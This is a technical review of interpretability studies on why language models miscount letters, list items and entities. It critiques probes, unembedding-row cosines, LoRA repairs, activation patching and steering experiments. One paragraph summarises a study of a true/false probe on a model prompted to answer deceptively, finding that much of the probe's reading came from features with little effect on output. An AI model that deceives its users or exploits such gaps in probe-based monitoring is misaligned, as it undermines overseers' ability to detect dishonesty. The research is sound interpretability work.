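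Misalignment can also be partial, in which case a weak readout and a constant prior can together cause an error. If the rows respond to the count with strength s, the logits are s(kc − k²/2), and the correct digit has the highest logit for any s above zero, provided nothing else affects the logits. The constant prior from the earlier example adds 3 to the logit of "1" and nothing to that of "3". With that prior, a word with three r's gets the answer "3" only if s is above 1.5.

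### The case for misalignment

Garcia mainly tests entity counting, in which a synthetic prompt mentions things of several kinds and the model has to say how many are of one kind. Linear probes recovered the count with an R² above 0.99 in Pythia, Qwen3 and Mistral models of 0.4 to 14 billion parameters. In Qwen3-8B, the output of a probe at layer 2, rounded to the nearest whole number, was correct on 96.0% of test prompts. In the main comparison, the model's own answer was correct 13.7% of the time, even when Garcia considered only the logits of the digits 1 to 9. Guessing among those digits would be correct 11.1% of the time.

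Garcia then measured the cosine between the probe's weights and the digit rows, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The table gives the absolute value of each cosine for Qwen3-8B and the model's accuracy on each task.

| What the probe predicts | Where | Cosine with the answer rows | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity count | Average over the entities' positions, all layers | 0.016 on average, at most 0.032 | 13.7% |
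| Entity count | Last position of the prompt, all layers | At most 0.014 | 13.7% |
| Entity count in natural sentences | Not given | 0.015 | 88.7% |
| Answer to a multiple-choice question | Not given | 0.31 to 0.48 | 70.2% |
| Nothing (random direction) | – | 0.013 | – |

From the first two rows, Garcia concludes that the model has the count but stores it where the output layer's digit rows cannot read it. The multiple-choice result supports this by showing that much larger cosines are possible. But the third row conflicts with this conclusion, because on natural sentences the cosine was just as close to zero and the model still got most of the counts right.

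### Small cosines are the default

Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular. In d dimensions, the size of their cosine is typically about 1/√d, which is 1/64, or about 0.016, for 4,096 dimensions. Garcia's cosines are therefore what one would expect if the probe direction had no special relation to the digit rows, and they are not evidence that training has moved the count away from the output.

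An output matrix can give a good readout even if its rows look random. Basri and Jacobs (2026) prove in *The SoftMax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* that even a randomly initialised output matrix can give accurate probabilities for a fairly large number of top tokens, provided the earlier layers produce a suitable final vector.

A cosine also leaves out how far the vector moves when the count changes. A digit's logit changes by the length of its row, times the distance the vector moves, times the cosine between the row and that movement. Garcia gives an average length of 1.455 for the digit rows. If one more entity moved the final vector by 20 units, a cosine of 0.03 would change the logit by 1.455 × 20 × 0.03, or about 0.87, multiplying the digit's odds by 2.4. Normalisation sets the length of a 4,096-number vector to 64 before any learned scaling,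 so a movement of 20 units would be large but possible.

A probe's weights also need not point in the direction in which the count moves the vector. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) distinguishes decoding probes, which predict a property from activations, from encoding probes, which predict the activations from the property. Suppose, for example, that a vector is (c + n, n), where c is the count and n is an unrelated quantity that varies from prompt to prompt. The best decoding probe has the weights (1, −1), because subtracting the second number from the first leaves c. But when the count rises by one, the vector moves by (1, 0). A digit row pointing along (1, 1) is therefore at right angles to the probe's weights, yet its logit rises with the count.

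Garcia partly checked for this by repeating the measurement in layers 31 to 35 with other kinds of probe. The study's standard probe, a ridge regression, gave a cosine of 0.011. A mean-difference probe, which uses the difference between the average vectors at different counts and so tracks how the vector changes with the count, gave 0.038. Garcia describes both as near or below the random value of 0.013, but 0.038 is about three times that value.

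### Which vector the cosine describes

The largest count cosines in the table and the low lens accuracy mentioned earlier (at most 23.4%) both come from averages over the positions of the counted entities, which the model never feeds into its output layer. At the last position of the prompt, lens accuracy was 41.6% at layer 26 and 38.6% at the final layer. If the digit rows did not respond to the count at all, accuracy there would be no higher than that of a constant answer.

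The best probes read layer 2 of 36 in Qwen3-8B and layer 3 of 24 in Pythia-410M, but layer 30 of 32 in Mistral-7B. If the count's direction at layer 2 does not align with the digit rows, the output layer may still be able to read the count, because more than thirty later layers could convert it into a usable form. A probe that succeeds this early may also be detecting something that grows with the count, such as the length of the passage, unless the prompts hold it fixed.

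Even the prompt's last position may be the wrong place to look. In one of Garcia's tests, unmodified Qwen3-8B never produced a digit as its first token, but it produced one within eight tokens on 99.7% of prompts. One likely reason is that some tokenizers encode a space and the digit after it as two tokens, so the next token after a prompt ending in "Count:" is normally a space. In Garcia's analysis, the space was one of the main tokens competing with the digits. Acharya and colleagues avoided this by ending such prompts with a space, so that the digit came next.

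So Garcia may have read the digit logits at least one token too early, before the model was due to choose a number. The same test gives some support for this. The unmodified model was right on 16.8% of prompts when Garcia immediately took the digit with the highest logit, and on 25.5% when Garcia let the model write up to eight tokens and scored the first digit among them.

The size of the gap depends heavily on such choices. In another run with up to eight tokens, accuracy was 38.8%, but in a run with up to fifteen it was 0.1%, because the model began to write out its reasoning. Accuracy reached 88.7% on natural sentences and 91% in the chat format, with room to reason. All these figures come from the same model with the same digit rows, so the rows can produce correct counts when the earlier layers give them a suitable vector, whatever causes the failures on the synthetic prompts. Venkatesh's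 experiments also support this, since the two larger Qwen2.5 models print correct counts of repeated words through their ordinary output layers.

### Why the rows might ignore counts

Garcia plausibly attributes the misalignment to ordinary training, which moves the row for "3" towards the vectors that come before a "3" in text. Most of these vectors come from dates, list numbers and similar uses, so training does little to align the row with the model's encoding of a count.

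Garcia also argues that once a row is at right angles to the count direction, training has almost no tendency to change that. This does not follow from how training works. For one training example, the gradient of the prediction error with respect to the row of token t is

(P(t) − y(t)) · h

where P(t) is the probability the model gives to t, and y(t) is 1 if t is the token that actually comes next and 0 if it is not. The component of this gradient along the count direction u is (P(t) − y(t)) times h · u. It does not vanish when the row is at right angles to u. Training will turn the row towards the count whenever the count helps to predict the digit.

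Garcia's own experiments fit this better. Training the digit rows on arithmetic for 3,000 steps left the average cosine near 0.01 and lowered counting accuracy from 24.5% to 18.0%. Training them on counting prompts raised the cosine from 0.0074 to 0.0280 and accuracy to 51.5%. The rows could therefore learn to follow the count when trained on counting prompts.

The second result also shows that the cosine has to change only a little for the model to give correct counts. After training on counts, the model was right about half the time, although the cosine was still below the 0.032 that Garcia treats as nearly orthogonal.

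### Retraining nine rows

The nine digit rows of Qwen3-8B contain 36,864 weights (9 × 4,096). Garcia retrained them on several hundred labelled prompts and left the rest of the model unchanged. The table compares the results on four tasks. In the first three columns of figures, the output could only be a digit from 1 to 9. For the last column, Garcia retrained the rows to outscore other tokens as well, and the output could be any token in the vocabulary.

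| Task | Unmodified model | Probe | Retrained rows, digits only | Retrained rows, any token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entities | 13.7% | 98.7% | 60.7% | 42.7% to 60.3% |
| Letters | 49.3% | 96.8% | 98.0% | 57.7% |
| Length of a list | 57.7% | 100.0% | 99.2% | 92.7% |
| Single-digit addition | 93.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 56.0% |

Garcia regards these gains as the main causal evidence that the digit rows cause the errors. But retraining the rows is equivalent to training a linear probe on the final vector and using it as the model's output layer. The gains show that the count can be decoded from the final vector, which is closer to the output than the activations most letter-counting probes use, but they don't show why the original rows gave the wrong answer. If the model had the right count and a strong constant prior towards "1", new rows could raise accuracy just as much by removing the prior.

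Another of Garcia's tests is even less informative. It added 100 to the logit of whichever digit the probe predicted and reached 98.7% accuracy on entities, exactly the same as the probe. The two accuracies had to match because such a large increase makes the model print whatever the probe predicts.

Competition from about 150,000 other tokens, which Garcia suggests as the cause, can't explain the drop from 98.7% to 60.7% on entities, because the test that gave 60.7% compared only the nine digits. Nine rows are also enough to match any linear probe of the same vector. If a probe of the final vector predicts the count as ĉ = w · h + b, then rows equal to k·w, with the constant kb − k²/2 added to the logit of each digit k, will choose the digit closest to ĉ. This works as long as the vector has a constant part that can supply the added term. The drop must therefore come from the way Garcia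 trained the rows, or from the fact that they read the final layer while the probe read layer 2.

Accuracy at each count suggests that the output layer's rows read a noisy version of the count. Accuracy was 92.3% for one and 100% for two, fell to 30.6% for seven, and rose again to 71.9% for nine. If the logit for digit k is kc − k²/2, where c is the estimated count, a middle digit such as "7" has the highest logit only when the estimate is between 6.5 and 7.5, while "9" has the highest logit for any estimate above 8.5. Errors in the estimate therefore reduce accuracy more for the middle digits.

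The model with rows trained only for the digit choice got no counts right when it could write freely. It produced no digits within eight tokens on any prompt, whereas the unmodified model nearly always did. When Garcia restricted its output to digits, accuracy returned to 59.2%.

Writing a digit at all is thus a separate problem from choosing the right one, as another of Garcia's experiments shows. Making the original digit rows two or three times longer, without changing their directions, raised accuracy among all tokens from 0% to about 26.5%, close to the 26.8% the model reached in that test when only digits were allowed. The longer rows made digits outscore other tokens but did not change which digit scored highest. Readout misalignment can therefore explain only errors in choosing between digits.

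Sunnam, Magazine and colleagues report a similar repair in the abstract of *The Unembedding Bottleneck*, on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML. They state that single-digit counts stay linearly decodable through the final layer and that the digit part of the unembedding matrix is orthogonal to the count. A probe-guided correction to that matrix restored counting accuracy "by up to 80%" across six models while changing about 0.001% of their parameters. The abstract gives no baseline, so it is unclear how accurate the corrected models were. This repair also fits the output matrix to counts, so it leaves open the same question about the original errors.

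### Repairing earlier layers

Garcia's other repair left the digit rows alone. It used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method of fine-tuning that keeps a weight matrix W fixed and learns a small addition to it:

W′ = W + BA

B and A are thin matrices. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, a rank-16 adaptation makes B 4,096 by 16 and A 16 by 4,096. Together they have 131,072 weights to train, compared with 16.8 million in W.

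Garcia applied LoRA to the query and value matrices in the attention heads of all 36 layers of Qwen3-8B, training 7.67 million weights in total. The query matrix helps determine which tokens a head attends to, and the value matrix helps determine what information it copies from them. The adapted model was right 83.1% of the time when it generated its answers freely, with a standard deviation of 7.2 percentage points over five runs.

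This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the digit rows cannot read a count. Garcia did not change them, yet they produced correct answers once the attention heads supplied different vectors. At layer 2, the cosine between the count probe and the digit rows was 0.0089 before the repair and 0.0070 after it, so the early cosine cannot distinguish a model that fails from one that succeeds. The cosine at the last layer might distinguish them. In an earlier LoRA experiment with 84.0% accuracy, Garcia found that it increased to 0.052, which is still only about half the value for features that the model normally outputs.

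Garcia proposes that this kind of LoRA works by making the correct digit easier for the output layer to read. Garcia's evidence is that the correct digit's median rank among all tokens at the final layer improved from 55,980 to 1. But in another analysis from the same study, the correct digit's average rank in the unmodified model was between 9 and 93, depending on the count. This is hard to reconcile with a median of 55,980, so the real improvement may be much smaller.

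A comparison of where to apply LoRA is also evidence against this explanation. The table shows entity-counting results from one training run for each part of the model. The key matrix, together with the query matrix, determines which positions a head attends to, and the output matrix determines how the head's result enters the residual stream.

| Part that LoRA changed | Accuracy in free writing | Median rank of the correct digit |
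|---|---|---|
| Key matrices | 49.5% | 1 |
| Query and value matrices | 63.5% | 9 |
| Query matrices | 67.0% | 14 |
| Value matrices | 68.0% | 229 |
| Output matrices | 87.0% | 22 |
| MLP blocks | 96.0% | 3,384 |

The most accurate version had the worst rank, and the least accurate one had the best. If the rank measured how well the output layer could read the count, and difficulty reading it were the main obstacle, more accurate versions should generally have had better ranks. A simpler explanation for the MLP result is that the model wrote some other token before the digit. The rank at the end of the prompt would then have been measured too early.

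### What this means for letters

The 60.7% for the retrained rows comes from the entity task, and the 83.1% for LoRA combines entities, letters and addition, so neither measures letter counting alone. In a separate LoRA comparison with two runs per task, accuracy in free writing was 86.5% for entities, 100% for addition and 51.2% for letters. Garcia suggests that the attention repair worked least well on letters because the model has to track one particular letter in each example.

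Retraining the digit rows gave the opposite order, with 98.0% on letters and 60.7% on entities. The letter score suggests that the final vector holds letter counts in a clear linear form, but it may partly reflect word length, repeated letters or a narrow set of templates. Acharya and colleagues tested 16 models, including Qwen3-8B, on their letter-counting task without the known shortcuts, and no probe on any model exceeded 66.3%. The two probes had roughly similar numbers of training examples, so much of the difference probably comes from the words and prompts.

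Unmodified Qwen3-8B is also more accurate at counting letters (49.3%) than entities (13.7%), so there is less error to explain. It may get many of the letter prompts right only by favouring the most common answers.

### A test of the answer rows together

A direction can have a small cosine with every digit row and still align with the differences between rows, which determine the answer. Suppose the rows are (20, 1), (20, 2) and (20, 3), and the count moves the vector along (0, 1). The cosines are only 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, but the difference between neighbouring rows is exactly (0, 1). The digit rows in Qwen3-8B also share a large common part, with an average cosine of 0.735 between them. But if two rows of equal length have that similarity, and each has a cosine of at most 0.032 with the count direction, then the cosine between their difference and the count direction is at most about 0.09.

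Acharya and colleagues tested the answer rows jointly in their 16 models and eleven tasks. They subtracted the average answer row from each answer row, projected the normalised final-layer vector at the answer position onto the space spanned by these centred rows, and trained a new probe on the projection. By the rule from Santoso and colleagues, the projection contains everything in the vector that can affect the choice between the answers. The test is therefore equivalent to training a probe on the differences between the answer logits, which is the measurement needed to find out whether a count reaches the output.

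With three worked examples in the prompt, probes on this part were 12 percentage points more accurate than probes on a random part with the same number of dimensions, so the answer rows do pick up information about the answers. But probes on this part were only 1.7 points more accurate than probes on the same number of principal components, the directions in which the vectors vary most, which Acharya and colleagues computed without using the answers. Without worked examples, they were 0.2 points less accurate than probes on the principal components. The answer rows are therefore not much better suited to the answers than directions chosen without using the answers.

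The space of the answer rows contained only a small part of the difference between the average vectors for different answers (a median of 7% of its squared length). A random space of 25 dimensions, enough for a task with all 26 letters as possible answers, would contain about 0.6% on average if the vectors had 4,096 numbers. The output layer therefore cannot read most of the difference between answers, but the part it can read is much larger than expected by chance. The 7% corresponds to a cosine of √0.07, or about 0.26, which is not directly comparable with Garcia's cosines because those concern single rows and one probe direction.

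A more informative measure is how much accuracy a probe loses when it can use only the part of the vector visible to the answer rows. Acharya and colleagues sorted the combinations of model and task into thirds by the size of the representation-output gap. The average loss was 1.6 points in the third with the smallest gaps, 5.1 in the middle third and 9.8 in the third with the largest. If the visible part carried no information about the answer, accuracy would drop to the level of guessing. The loss grows with the gap, which fits a partial misalignment, but Acharya and colleagues caution that this does not show that the misalignment causes the gap, because the visible part is contained in the full vector.

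Most of the eleven tasks in these averages do not involve counting, so the averages do not establish how much information about a letter count reaches the digit logits.

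## What activation patching and other interventions establish

Probes and the logit lens only read a model's activations. To find out whether a count affects the answer, a researcher has to change an activation. The most common way is activation patching, which Kaplan and colleagues used to move a word's last vector into another prompt. The method is also called causal tracing or interchange intervention, among other names (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*).

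### Patching "apple" into "ada"

Datta and colleagues patched activations between prompts such as "The number of a's in apple is", where the right answer is 1, and "The number of a's in ada is", where it is 2. They call the apple prompt clean and the ada prompt corrupted. The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Run the corrupted prompt and record the logits.
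3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one activation, such as the output of a single attention head at the last position, with the one saved from the clean run.

They score each run by how strongly it favours the clean prompt's answer, which is "1" in this example:

Δ = L("1") − average logit of the two most probable wrong answers

The wrong answers are usually "2" and "3". The restoration score then gives the share of the difference between the two prompts that the patch makes up:

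restoration = (Δ patched − Δ corrupted) / (Δ clean − Δ corrupted)

Suppose Δ is 2 on the clean prompt and −1 on the corrupted one. If the patch raises Δ on the corrupted prompt to 0.5, the restoration is (0.5 + 1) / (2 + 1), or 50%. If the patch changes nothing, the restoration is 0%. If it lowers Δ to −1.3, the restoration is −10%.

A positive score means that the patched activation differs between the two prompts in a way that affects the answer, but it doesn't identify which difference matters. "Apple" has fewer a's than "ada", but it is also longer and more common. If a model favoured "1" more strongly for common words, a patch could restore that preference without transferring a count. Patching between two words with the same count would measure how much of the effect comes from differences other than the count. Using matched words, such as "little" and "eleven" from the final counting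 task of Acharya and colleagues, would reduce these differences.

### Restoring and disrupting

Patching an activation from a clean run into a corrupted run tests whether that activation is enough to restore the clean behaviour, while patching in the other direction tests whether the behaviour depends on it. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such methods for non-experts, describes a successful restoring patch as evidence that the activation was causally sufficient in the target context. The finding is limited to that context because the rest of the corrupted run still contributes to the output.

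*PatchLens* also takes an unchanged output to mean that the relevant information was elsewhere, but that doesn't always follow, because components can work together. Suppose two attention heads both carry the count to the answer position. The table shows what happens when a researcher patches only one of them.

| | Restoring one head in the corrupted run | Disrupting one head in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
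| Either head is enough | The clean answer returns | Nothing changes |
| The model needs both heads | Nothing changes | The clean answer disappears |

If either head is enough, the intact head compensates for the disrupted one, so a researcher who only disrupts heads one at a time would conclude that neither matters. Restoring heads one at a time would miss them if the model needs both.

Datta and colleagues patched only in the restoring direction, so their results can't show that a component is necessary and may miss heads that work only in combination. Such combinations are plausible in letter counting because the count depends on both the letter and the word. Some of their pairs changed both, for example from "a's in apple" to "p's in ada". In those pairs, a head that carries only the letter or only the spelling might restore very little on its own.

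### What can distort a restoration score

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) found that patching experiments can lead to different conclusions depending on the metric used and how the prompt is corrupted.

Datta and colleagues chose logits over probabilities for their restoration score. This was a good choice, because a score based on probabilities could have missed a component that helps the right answer while a wrong one is far ahead. A token's probability changes less with its logit when the token is unlikely. Raising the logit by one unit takes the probability from 50% to 73%, but only from 1% to 2.7%. Their argument that probabilities are too sensitive to small logit changes when the right answer is already unlikely is therefore wrong.

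The logit score also has a weakness. It compares the right digit with the average of two rivals, so it can rise even when the model is no closer to printing the right digit. Suppose a word has three r's and the logits of "1", "2" and "3" are 3, 1 and 1. Δ is then 1 − 2, or −1. A patch that lowers only the logit of "2", from 1 to −1, raises Δ to 0, although "1" still leads "3" by two.

Averaging can mislead too. Datta and colleagues combined scores from different templates and positions with a weighted mean, in which each score's weight is its own absolute size:

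weighted mean = Σ |s| · s / Σ |s|

The weighted mean is meant to keep many near-zero scores from hiding a strong effect, but a large value may describe only a few cases. For example, if 95 scores are zero and five are −12%, the weighted mean is −12%, while the ordinary mean is −0.6%.

A patch can also put the model into a state that no real prompt would produce. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, warns that breaking a model's behaviour in this way reveals little about how the model normally works. Activations from another real prompt are less likely to do this than zeros, but the combination can still be unnatural. For example, after a patch from "apple", one head's output fits "apple" while everything else at that position fits "ada". The greater risk with zeros may partly explain why Llama-3.2-3B counted repeated words less accurately when Venkatesh set an MLP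 block's output to zero than when he set it to its average.

### Scattered effects and one negative head

Datta and colleagues patched the residual stream after each layer, the MLP blocks, and individual attention heads, at all token positions. Patching the residual stream at the word itself has to work in early layers, because it amounts to changing the word. They report that the effect moves to later positions from the middle layers onwards, which is more informative.

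Datta and colleagues found no head that specialises in carrying letters to the answer position. Restoration effects were mostly below 5% and appeared in many layers, and the heads' attention patterns showed no sign of a dedicated route. The weighted mean favours large scores, which makes this finding more credible, although positive and negative scores could still have cancelled out. It is unclear how these small effects fit with their statement that they inspected heads with a restoration of at least 0.3, which would be 30% on the same scale.

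The patching results don't establish the suggested explanation that the model may combine information incompletely because it is fragmented across heads. If the heads' effects add up, twenty heads that each restore 5% of the difference could together restore all of it. Heads that work only in combination would have small individual scores even in a model that counts perfectly. Patching progressively larger groups of heads would show how much they restore together.

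The closest thing to direct evidence of suppression is one head in Qwen2.5-3B with a restoration of about −10% to −15%. Inserting this head's clean output made the model favour the right answer less. A constant prior can't produce such a score, because a component that adds the same vector to every prompt has the same output in both runs, so swapping it changes nothing. This head must respond to the word or the letter in a way that works against the right answer.

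Datta and colleagues describe the head as "L32 H4", head 4 of the final layer, and connect it with the 9% suppression that the logit lens attributed to that layer's heads. But Qwen2.5-3B has 36 layers. If the label is right, three or four more layers follow, depending on whether the numbering starts at zero or one, and the head is outside the last two layers, where the lens found most of the suppression. If the label is a mistake, the head may still be in the final layer. Until the head's layer is known, the patching result doesn't clearly confirm the lens result.

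The head may also be lowering whichever answer is leading, whether or not it is right. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* describes some late components in GPT-2 that do this. In most of the pairs that Datta and colleagues kept, the right answer was probably also the leading one, so their scores can't distinguish between the two explanations.

### The prompts that the selection left out

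Datta and colleagues kept a pair of prompts only if it met two conditions:

Δ clean − Δ corrupted > 0.5

Δ clean > 0

The first condition keeps the denominator of the restoration score away from zero, where the scores would become erratic. The second requires the right digit to be above the average of its two rivals on the clean prompt. The model can still output the wrong digit, because one rival can be ahead of the right one, but the condition excludes the clearest failures.

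The patching results therefore mostly describe how information about the word and the letter reaches the output when it helps the right answer, and they don't explain why the model fails on other prompts. Even on failing prompts, patching between words would miss a constant prior, because it cancels out in the comparison between runs. Most of the clean prompts that passed the second condition probably had 1 as the right answer, since Qwen2.5-3B nearly always answers "1".

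The discarded pairs could help show whether the model responds to the count. If its preferences varied at random from word to word, some pairs would pass the first condition by chance, but about as many would have a difference below −0.5. If the model responds to the count, pairs above 0.5 should be clearly more common. Datta and colleagues don't report how many pairs were above 0.5 and how many were below −0.5.

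### Changing late layers on wrong answers

Ait Hou and colleagues did intervene on failures, but in counting list items rather than letters. Their probes usually recovered the true length of the lists that a model miscounted, which raised the question of whether changing a late layer would make the model give the right answer.

Different models made different errors on the same 1,300 prompts. When the lists contained common English words, Qwen2.5-32B counted every ten-item list correctly but only 5% of eleven-item lists, for which it usually answered "12". Gemma 2 27B also tended to replace odd lengths with nearby even numbers. Llama 3.1-70B's wrong answers were nearly always too low, and OLMo 2-32B's errors were concentrated on a few mid-sized numbers. All seven models did better on lists of random strings than on lists of common words, although the random strings had about four times as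 many tokens per item.

The Qwen and Gemma models write "11" as two tokens, and the first is "1" for every length from 10 to 15. The probe reads the position from which the model writes that first digit, but the error arises one position later, where the model chooses the second. For a list of eleven items, after the first "1" of the answer, Qwen2.5-32B gave "2" a probability of 88.5% and the correct "1" 11.1%. The probe's success therefore doesn't establish that the length was equally available at the later position.

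The main intervention multiplied the output of one late MLP block by −0.5, which reverses its direction and halves its size. In a first test on eight errors by Qwen2.5-32B, changing the best layer this way corrected six. An equally small test on Gemma 2 27B suggested a success rate of about 69%. But with so few errors and so many layers to choose from, the best layer's success rate will be partly due to luck.

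Ait Hou and colleagues then used all the errors on lists of 11, 13 and 15 common words. They randomly split the errors in half, chose the best of 16 late layers on one half, and tested it on the other, repeating this 20 times. The table gives the average share of errors corrected and its standard deviation across the splits.

| Model | Errors | Corrected in the test half |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 102 | 20% ± 6 |
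| Qwen2.5-14B | 103 | 25% ± 5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 112 | 5.5% ± 2.2 |

The correction rate in Gemma is much lower, although Gemma makes the same kind of error and its probe is about as accurate. Ait Hou and colleagues also could not predict which models would respond to the change. Under a rule they had fixed in advance, it should have done almost nothing in Mistral-Small-24B, but it corrected 28% of that model's errors.

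Even in Qwen, the change corrected 84 answers but broke 182 that had been right. Varying the size of the block's output instead of reversing it raised accuracy on even lengths from 75.5% to 86.5% but lowered accuracy on odd lengths from 65.3% to 58.1%. If the block were only suppressing a correct count, weakening it should improve accuracy at all lengths. These results look more like a shift in which numbers the model tends to output. Many of the original errors were also off by only one, so a disturbance unrelated to the count could have corrected some of them. Ait Hou and colleagues describe a random control for their next intervention but not for this one.

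That intervention, called steering, adds a vector to the residual stream while the model generates its answer. Let μ(n) be the average vector for lists of n items. For a list with the true length N that the model had counted as M, they added

β · (μ(N) − μ(M)), with β equal to 2, 4 or 8

Steering pushes the vector from the typical state for the wrong number towards the typical state for the right one, at two to eight times the natural distance. The best settings corrected about 33% of the errors in Qwen2.5-32B, 43% in Qwen2.5-14B and 28% in Gemma. Steering worked in Gemma although reversing an MLP block had not. But on lists Gemma had counted correctly before steering, accuracy fell from 100% to 35%.

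In another variant, Ait Hou and colleagues edited the vector so that the probe would decode the target count from it, and found no effect. If the target was the true length, as in the steering experiment, the edit changed very little, because the probe already decoded the right number for most of these errors. The result would then be only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the count that the probe decodes. A more informative test would be to insert a number that the probe did not already decode and check whether the answer moves towards it.

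Changing the prompt worked far better than any of these edits. When Ait Hou and colleagues had the models write out the items before giving the number, Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma 2 27B reached 98% to 100% accuracy.

### Counts that models demonstrably use

Interventions can show that a model uses a count. The most detailed example is *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI developer Anthropic of how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text with a fixed line width. The model has to track the number of characters in the current line, compare it with the width of earlier lines, and determine whether the next word fits.

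A linear probe after an early layer predicted the number of characters in the line of text with an R² of 0.985. Gurnee and colleagues also averaged the model's vectors for each count from 1 to 150. The averages form a twisting curve, with 95% of their variation in six dimensions. The researchers caution that the probe's accuracy doesn't mean the model represents the count along a single straight line.

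They then tested whether the model uses those dimensions. Removing them from an early layer greatly worsened the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. In a more precise test, they used a text with a limit of 50 characters in which the current line had 42 characters and the next word, "aluminum", did not fit. They replaced the average vector for 42 characters with the average vector for another count c:

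a′ = a − μ(42) + μ(c)

Editing the count changed whether the model predicted a line break, even when the researchers restricted the edit to the six dimensions. They applied the edit at three neighbouring layers and at the last two tokens, keeping the counts at those tokens consistent with each other.

The study also shows that a search for a count can easily fail. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to understand the task with probes and patching alone, and made little progress. They had not separated the number of characters so far from the line width, did not expect the model to represent the width only at line breaks, and had begun with probes that look for a single direction. They found the right quantities only after breaking the activations down into a large set of learned features.

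A single-direction edit can fail even when a model uses the count. Suppose the vectors for one, two and three are (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 0). A probe can recover the count from the first number alone. But changing only that number from 1 to 2 gives (2, 0), which is not the vector for any count, so later layers may not treat it as a two. Gurnee and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing the whole average vector.

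Claude 3.5 Haiku also builds its character count from the outputs of many attention heads. Predictions of the count from five important heads in the first layer reach an R² of 0.93, and predictions from 11 heads in the first two layers reach 0.97. A model can therefore count well while spreading the count over many heads, which weakens the suggestion by Datta and colleagues that fragmentation explains the errors on letters. However, line breaking requires less precision than letter counting. Probes for the character count were typically off by about five characters, which is too inaccurate for counting the letters in a word.

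Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, tested a prediction about specific numbers. They asked Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to count fruit names in lists of up to nine. Their hypothesis was that the activations at each item contain a running count, which later items continue. If so, replacing k items' activations in a target list with those from a source list should lead to the answer

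source length + target length − k

For example, patching two items from a list of five into a list of four should give the answer seven, because the patched items carry a count of five and the two remaining items of the target list raise it to seven. The table gives the average probability of the predicted number when the patch included both the fruit names and the commas between them.

| Items patched | Llama 3, question first | Qwen2.5, question first | Llama 3, question last | Qwen2.5, question last |
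|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0% | 1% | 16% |
| 2 | 70% | 82% | 0% | 10% |
| 3 | 86% | 100% | 12% | 23% |

When the question comes first and at least two items are patched, the answers follow the prediction closely. This is much stronger evidence than a probe can give, because the models produced a specific new number that followed from the edit. Patching a single item failed, which is a problem for the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which the last patched item holds the whole running count. Patching only the two fruit names, without the comma, also had a weaker effect (17% in Llama 3 and 58% in Qwen2.5).

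With a second set of patches, Hasani and colleagues tested whether the models report the largest running count in the list, which is either the source length or the number of unpatched items in the target list. When the question came first and two items were patched, the number expected under this hypothesis had an average probability of 66% in Llama 3 and 91% in Qwen2.5. The researchers also computed vectors that shift the count in lists of fruit and added them to lists of animals. The models' answers matched the expected ones 68% of the time on average, so the representation of the count seems partly independent of what the model is counting.

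Both studies concern tasks that the models do well, unlike letter counting. The fruits in a list and the words in a line also have separate positions, so a running count can grow from one position to the next. The letters of a single-token word all share one position, so a model that answers in one step has no sequence of letters along which to run such a count.

### Removing what a probe reads

A researcher can also remove a count instead of replacing it with another. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced this approach in *Amnesic Probing* (2020) to test whether a model needs a property that a probe can decode. They removed properties such as part of speech from the representations of BERT, an early language model, and measured how its word predictions changed. The probe's accuracy on a property did not correlate with how much the model's predictions depended on that property.

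In a model that always answers "1", removing the letter count can't change the printed answer much, but it could still show whether the digit logits depend on the count. If the logit of "3" is higher for words with three r's before the removal but not afterwards, the removed information was affecting the logits. The test requires removing the count completely while leaving other properties intact. If the same directions also encode word length, losing the length could change the logits.

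A probe may also combine information that the model uses with information that it doesn't. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) examined a probe for true and false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, under prompts that told the model to answer deceptively. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an activation into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They ranked these features by how closely they aligned with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each one. Only 2 features were in the top 16 of both rankings.

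They then removed groups of features and measured how often the model's answer changed:

| Removed features | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| High in both rankings | 13% to 27%, depending on the number of features |
| High only in the probe ranking | 6% |
| Random | 1% |

Features that ranked high only for the probe had little effect on the answers, but removing them changed the probe's reading about five times as much as removing the features that ranked high in both rankings. Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18% of the answers, so the model did use part of what the probe read. These figures come from one layer of one model and don't concern counting, but they show that a probe can separate the two classes almost perfectly even when much of its reading comes from features with little influence on the output. The same could be true of a letter-count probe.

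### The missing experiment for letters

The obvious test for letter counting is to edit the decoded count on prompts that a model gets wrong and measure whether the digit logits shift to match. Datta and colleagues didn't run this experiment, and Garcia's repairs retrain parts of the model instead of editing the count it represents.

The matched words "little", "letter" and "eleven", with one, two and three e's, would be suitable material. Suppose a model answers "1" when asked for the number of e's in "eleven". A researcher could compute average vectors for each count from many such words, at a middle layer, and then replace a three with a two:

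h′ = h − μ(3) + μ(2)

The researcher should make this edit once at the word position and once at the answer position. The table shows how the logit of "2" should change relative to the other digits under three explanations of the wrong answer.

| Explanation | Edit at the word | Edit at the answer position |
|---|---|---|
| A constant prior outweighs the count | "2" rises | "2" rises |
| The count gets lost on the way to the answer | No change | "2" rises |
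| The model does not respond to the decoded count | No change | No change |

The printed answer is a poor measure here because it can stay the same when the logits change. In the earlier example of a constant prior, the model prints "1" whether a word has two r's or three, but the logit of "2" is equal to that of "3" for words with three r's and two units higher for words with two.

To test for suppression, the researcher would also have to record what each late component adds to the logits. If a late component partly cancels the evidence for the represented count, the logit for "2" could rise, stay level or fall overall, depending on how strong the suppression is. A component that suppresses the right count should lower the logit for "2" by more after the edit than before it.

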